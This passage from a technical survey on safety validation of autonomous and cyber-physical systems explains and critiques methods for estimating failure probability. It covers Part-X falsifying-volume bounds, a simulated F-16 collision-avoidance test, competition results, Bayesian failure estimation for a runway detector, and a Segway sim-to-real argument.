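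A tester can avoid this problem by reserving part of the budget for independent random tests. With ten input numbers and 1,500 simulations, Hybrid Corner-Random uses 750 of the simulations to test random inputs. If all 750 pass, the failure probability under the distribution those inputs were drawn from is below 0.4% at 95% confidence. The corner tests are extra evidence, but the formula does not apply to them.

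### Part-X: estimating how much of the space fails

Part-X is designed to give a useful answer even when it finds no counterexample. It estimates the falsifying volume, which is the share of the search space that violates the requirement, and maps where the violations are likely to be. It works as follows:

1. Treat the whole search space as one undecided region. Cut each undecided region into equal parts, usually two, along a randomly chosen input.
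2. Simulate some inputs spread across each new region, then let expected improvement choose more, which favours low scores.
3. Fit a separate Gaussian process to the scores in each region.
4. At many random points in the region, compute the predicted mean minus and plus 1.96 standard deviations. The lowest and highest results give a plausible range for the score, without any more simulations.
5. If the whole range is above zero, label the region satisfying. If it is all below zero, label the region violating. Otherwise leave the region undecided and return to step 1.
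6. Keep testing the labelled regions occasionally, and reopen any whose label no longer fits the data.

For example, if a region's predicted mean is 2 everywhere with a standard deviation of 0.5, the range runs from 1.02 to 2.98 and Part-X labels the region satisfying. With a mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation, the range runs from −0.48 to 1.48, so Part-X cuts the region again. Part-X stops when the budget runs out, or when every region has a label or is too small to cut.

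Pedrielli and colleagues prove probabilistic limits on the volume that Part-X labels wrongly. They assume that the score is smooth within each of some collection of regions, that the settings of the Gaussian processes are known, and that the first models predict held-out scores well. For a region with *n* tests, the limit on the wrongly labelled share is at least

(ln(1/α) + 2 ln *n* + 1)/*n*,

where α is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. For 40 tests and α = 0.05, this is 28%, so the guarantee is weak unless a region receives many tests. Results of this kind also normally require independent random tests, whereas expected improvement chooses some of Part-X's tests on the basis of earlier scores.

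#### The F-16 experiment

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 whose software must pull the aircraft up before it hits the ground. The search varied three starting angles. At each of several starting altitudes, they ran Part-X 50 times, with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and also simulated 250,000 uniform random inputs. The last two columns are in parts per million of the search space.

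| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Did random sampling find one? | Estimated falsifying volume | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | yes | 687 | 702 |
| 2,338 | 35 | yes | 4.9 | 12 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | no | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | no | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| 2,350 | 0 | no | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 2,400 | 0 | no | 0 | none given |

At 2,338.4 feet, all 250,000 random tests passed, so the failing share is at most 12 parts per million at 95% confidence. Part-X did find failures, and its estimate of the failing share is consistent with that bound.

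With the starting altitude a tenth of a foot higher, Part-X found no failures but gave almost the same estimate. The lowest altitude margin it found rose by the same amount, from −0.04 to 0.06 feet, so the failures had probably disappeared. A small positive estimate can therefore mean either that failures are rare or that there are only near misses.

The published bounds match the average of the 50 estimates plus or minus about two standard deviations, with negative values replaced by zero. They therefore measure how much the estimates vary between runs. If every run misses the same failures and estimates a volume of zero, both bounds are zero.

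### Part-X's bounds in the competition

Part-X's developers also supplied volume bounds for the 2026 competition, from ten runs per requirement, each of up to 2,000 simulations. Khandait and colleagues publish the bounds but do not analyse them in depth.

The random-sampling results offer a rough check. On CCx, the requirement on all the gaps in the chain of cars, seven random searches in the free format found a counterexample after an average of 338.1 simulations, and three used all 1,500 without finding one. Together, they found seven counterexamples in about 6,870 simulations, a rate of 0.1%. The estimates below use the same calculation.

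| Requirement and format | Share of failing inputs, from random sampling | Part-X's bounds | Part-X runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT54 (fourth gear), fixed | 2.1% | 0 to 7.7% | 10 |
| AT52 (second gear), fixed | 1.3% | 0 to 0 | 10 |
| AT6b (engine and road speed), fixed | 0.2% | 3.4% to 19.7% | 10 |
| CCx, free | 0.1% | 0 to 0 | 9 |
| CCx, fixed | 0.07% | 0 to 0 | 10 |
| CC4 (last two cars), free and fixed | under 0.02% | 0 to 0 | 0 |

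On CCx in the free format, nine of the ten runs found a counterexample, but both bounds are zero. AT52 shows the same problem more clearly, because Part-X falsified it in every run, after only 66.5 simulations on average. On AT6b, the lower bound is too high, at 16 times the random-sampling estimate.

On CC4, Part-X found no counterexample in either format, and the bounds are again zero. But CRLFal falsified CC4 in eight of ten runs. Without the other entries, a tester could easily have read Part-X's result as evidence of safety.

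The competition report does not explain these zeros. There are several possible explanations, and they do not fit all the cases equally well.

The table of bounds includes values as small as 0.0027%, so its rounding cannot have turned 1.3% or 0.1% into zero. It could have hidden only a much smaller volume, perhaps on CC4.

A very small falsifying set could also explain why a search finds nothing on CC4. In the fixed format, an input to the chain of cars has 40 numbers. If a violation only required 20 of them to each be in a particular half of its range, about one input in a million would violate the requirement. A method that learns from the cars' behaviour during the run can still find such inputs. This explanation does not work for AT52, where random sampling found counterexamples easily.

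In the free format, Part-X joined its control points with smooth curves, which may have excluded signals that other tools could use. This difference in inputs cannot explain the result on CC4 in the fixed format, where CRLFal succeeded.

**Model error** seems the most likely explanation for CCx and AT52. With the competition settings, Part-X needs at least 20 new simulations each time it examines an undecided region, so 2,000 simulations allow at most 100 examinations. Halving the range of each of 40 inputs once would create about a trillion regions. Most of Part-X's regions must therefore span the full range of most inputs, each represented by a few dozen tests. Part-X also estimates a region's lowest score from random points, which may all miss the small area around a counterexample it has already found.

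A tester can check the labels by running new, independent random tests inside the regions that Part-X has labelled satisfying. If all of them pass, the 3/*N* bound applies to those regions.

### How likely a failure is in use

The falsifying volume weights every input equally, but some inputs are far more common in use than others. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds an operational model, *p*(*x*), which describes how likely each input is in normal use.

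The main case is a neural network that detects runways in camera images so that an aircraft can land itself. The search varied the approach angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and a flight simulator produced the images. A failure was a runway that the network did not detect. The operational model gave the angle a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and made short distances more likely than long ones.

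The method needs only a pass or a fail from each simulation. A Gaussian process, passed through a function that keeps its output between 0 and 1, predicts the probability of failure at each input. Each round then simulates three new inputs:

- one where the prediction is most uncertain, to look for unknown failures
- one near the predicted boundary between passing and failing
- one drawn from the predicted failures, with likely inputs favoured.

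The choice of the first two inputs also favours likely conditions at the start, but this preference fades so that the search eventually covers the whole space. At the end, the method estimates the failure probability from a grid of 500 × 500 inputs:

*P*(failure) ≈ Σ *p*(*x*ᵢ) *g*(*x*ᵢ) / Σ *p*(*x*ᵢ).

Here *g*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure at *x*ᵢ and 0 otherwise, so the 250,000 evaluations require no further simulations.

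The failure probability can depend heavily on the operational model. Suppose the detector failed at every angle above 5 degrees. Those angles make up a third of the permitted range, but 5 degrees is four standard deviations above the mean, so the failure probability would be only 0.003%. If the true standard deviation were 1 degree instead of 0.5, the probability would be 2.3%, about 700 times higher, even though the detector would fail at the same angles.

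Moss and colleagues also tested the method on artificial problems with known failure probabilities, including two problems with several separate failure regions. They report that it gave more accurate estimates than existing sampling methods did, with orders of magnitude fewer simulations. The method was already supporting work to certify an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

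A failure region that the surrogate misses adds nothing to the sum, so the estimate can be too low. The grid also becomes too large to evaluate when there are many inputs, since ten inputs at 500 values each would need about 10^27 points. Moss and colleagues suggest adaptive sampling for such cases. Because the runway search varied only angle and distance, its estimate does not cover failures from other causes, such as a dirty lens.

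### From the simulator to the real system

Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, extend a simulated result to a real machine by measuring the simulator's error. Their theorem covers requirements that a condition must always hold, or must hold at some point, and uses three quantities:

- *h*\*, the lowest robustness in the simulator over all permitted environments
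- ε, a limit that the difference between the simulated and real runs stays within with probability at least 1 − λ, in every environment
- *L*, the most that robustness can change per unit of difference between the runs.

If the two runs differ by at most ε, their robustness differs by at most *L*ε. So if *h*\* is at least *L*ε, the real system meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − λ in every permitted environment.

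The Caltech researchers applied this to a Segway that drives itself between goals and must keep its tilt below 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees). An environment consisted of two goals on a 5 × 5 grid and the time when the Segway switched from one to the other. Bayesian optimisation ran for 300 iterations, and the lowest robustness it found had settled at 0.225 by about the 125th. The researchers compared 300 pairs of simulated and real runs and found that the tilt error stayed within 0.125 at least 95% of the time. Since *L* is 1 here and 0.225 exceeds 0.125, they concluded that the real Segway would meet the requirement with probability at least 95%.

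This conclusion depends on 0.225 being the true minimum, which the researchers assumed because their optimiser converges in the long run. There are 625 pairs of goals, so 300 simulations could not try each pair even once, let alone with different switching times. If some untested environment has a robustness below 0.125, the theorem does not apply.

The 95% figure is an estimate. If 15 of the 300 pairs exceeded the error limit, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of exceeding it is about 3% to 8%. The large errors might also be concentrated in a few environments, but the theorem requires the limit to hold in each one.

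As a check, the researchers ran the real Segway seven times in the worst environment they had found, and it stayed within the predicted range each time. By the random-test formula, seven passes only show that the failure probability in that environment is below about 35%. A Segway that failed one time in five would still have a 21% chance of passing all seven runs.

*Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) derives a lower bound on a real system's robustness without directly testing that system. The bound assumes limits on the noise and on how fast robustness can change, and it holds only with a chosen probability.

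The inequality that Akella and colleagues use for passes also works for failures. With the Segway's error limit of 0.125, a simulated run in a given environment supports these conclusions:

| Simulated robustness | What to expect from the real Segway |
|---|---|
| 0.125 or more | it passes with probability at least 95% |
| between −0.125 and 0.125 | it may pass or fail |
| below −0.125 | it fails with probability at least 95% |

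A search that stops at the first negative score will often end in the middle row. The AT1 counterexample falls there unless the simulated speed is accurate to within 0.2 miles per hour. A tester who cares about the real car could keep searching for a larger violation. The Segway study does not show how often simulated failures recur on hardware, because its search found no failures to replay.
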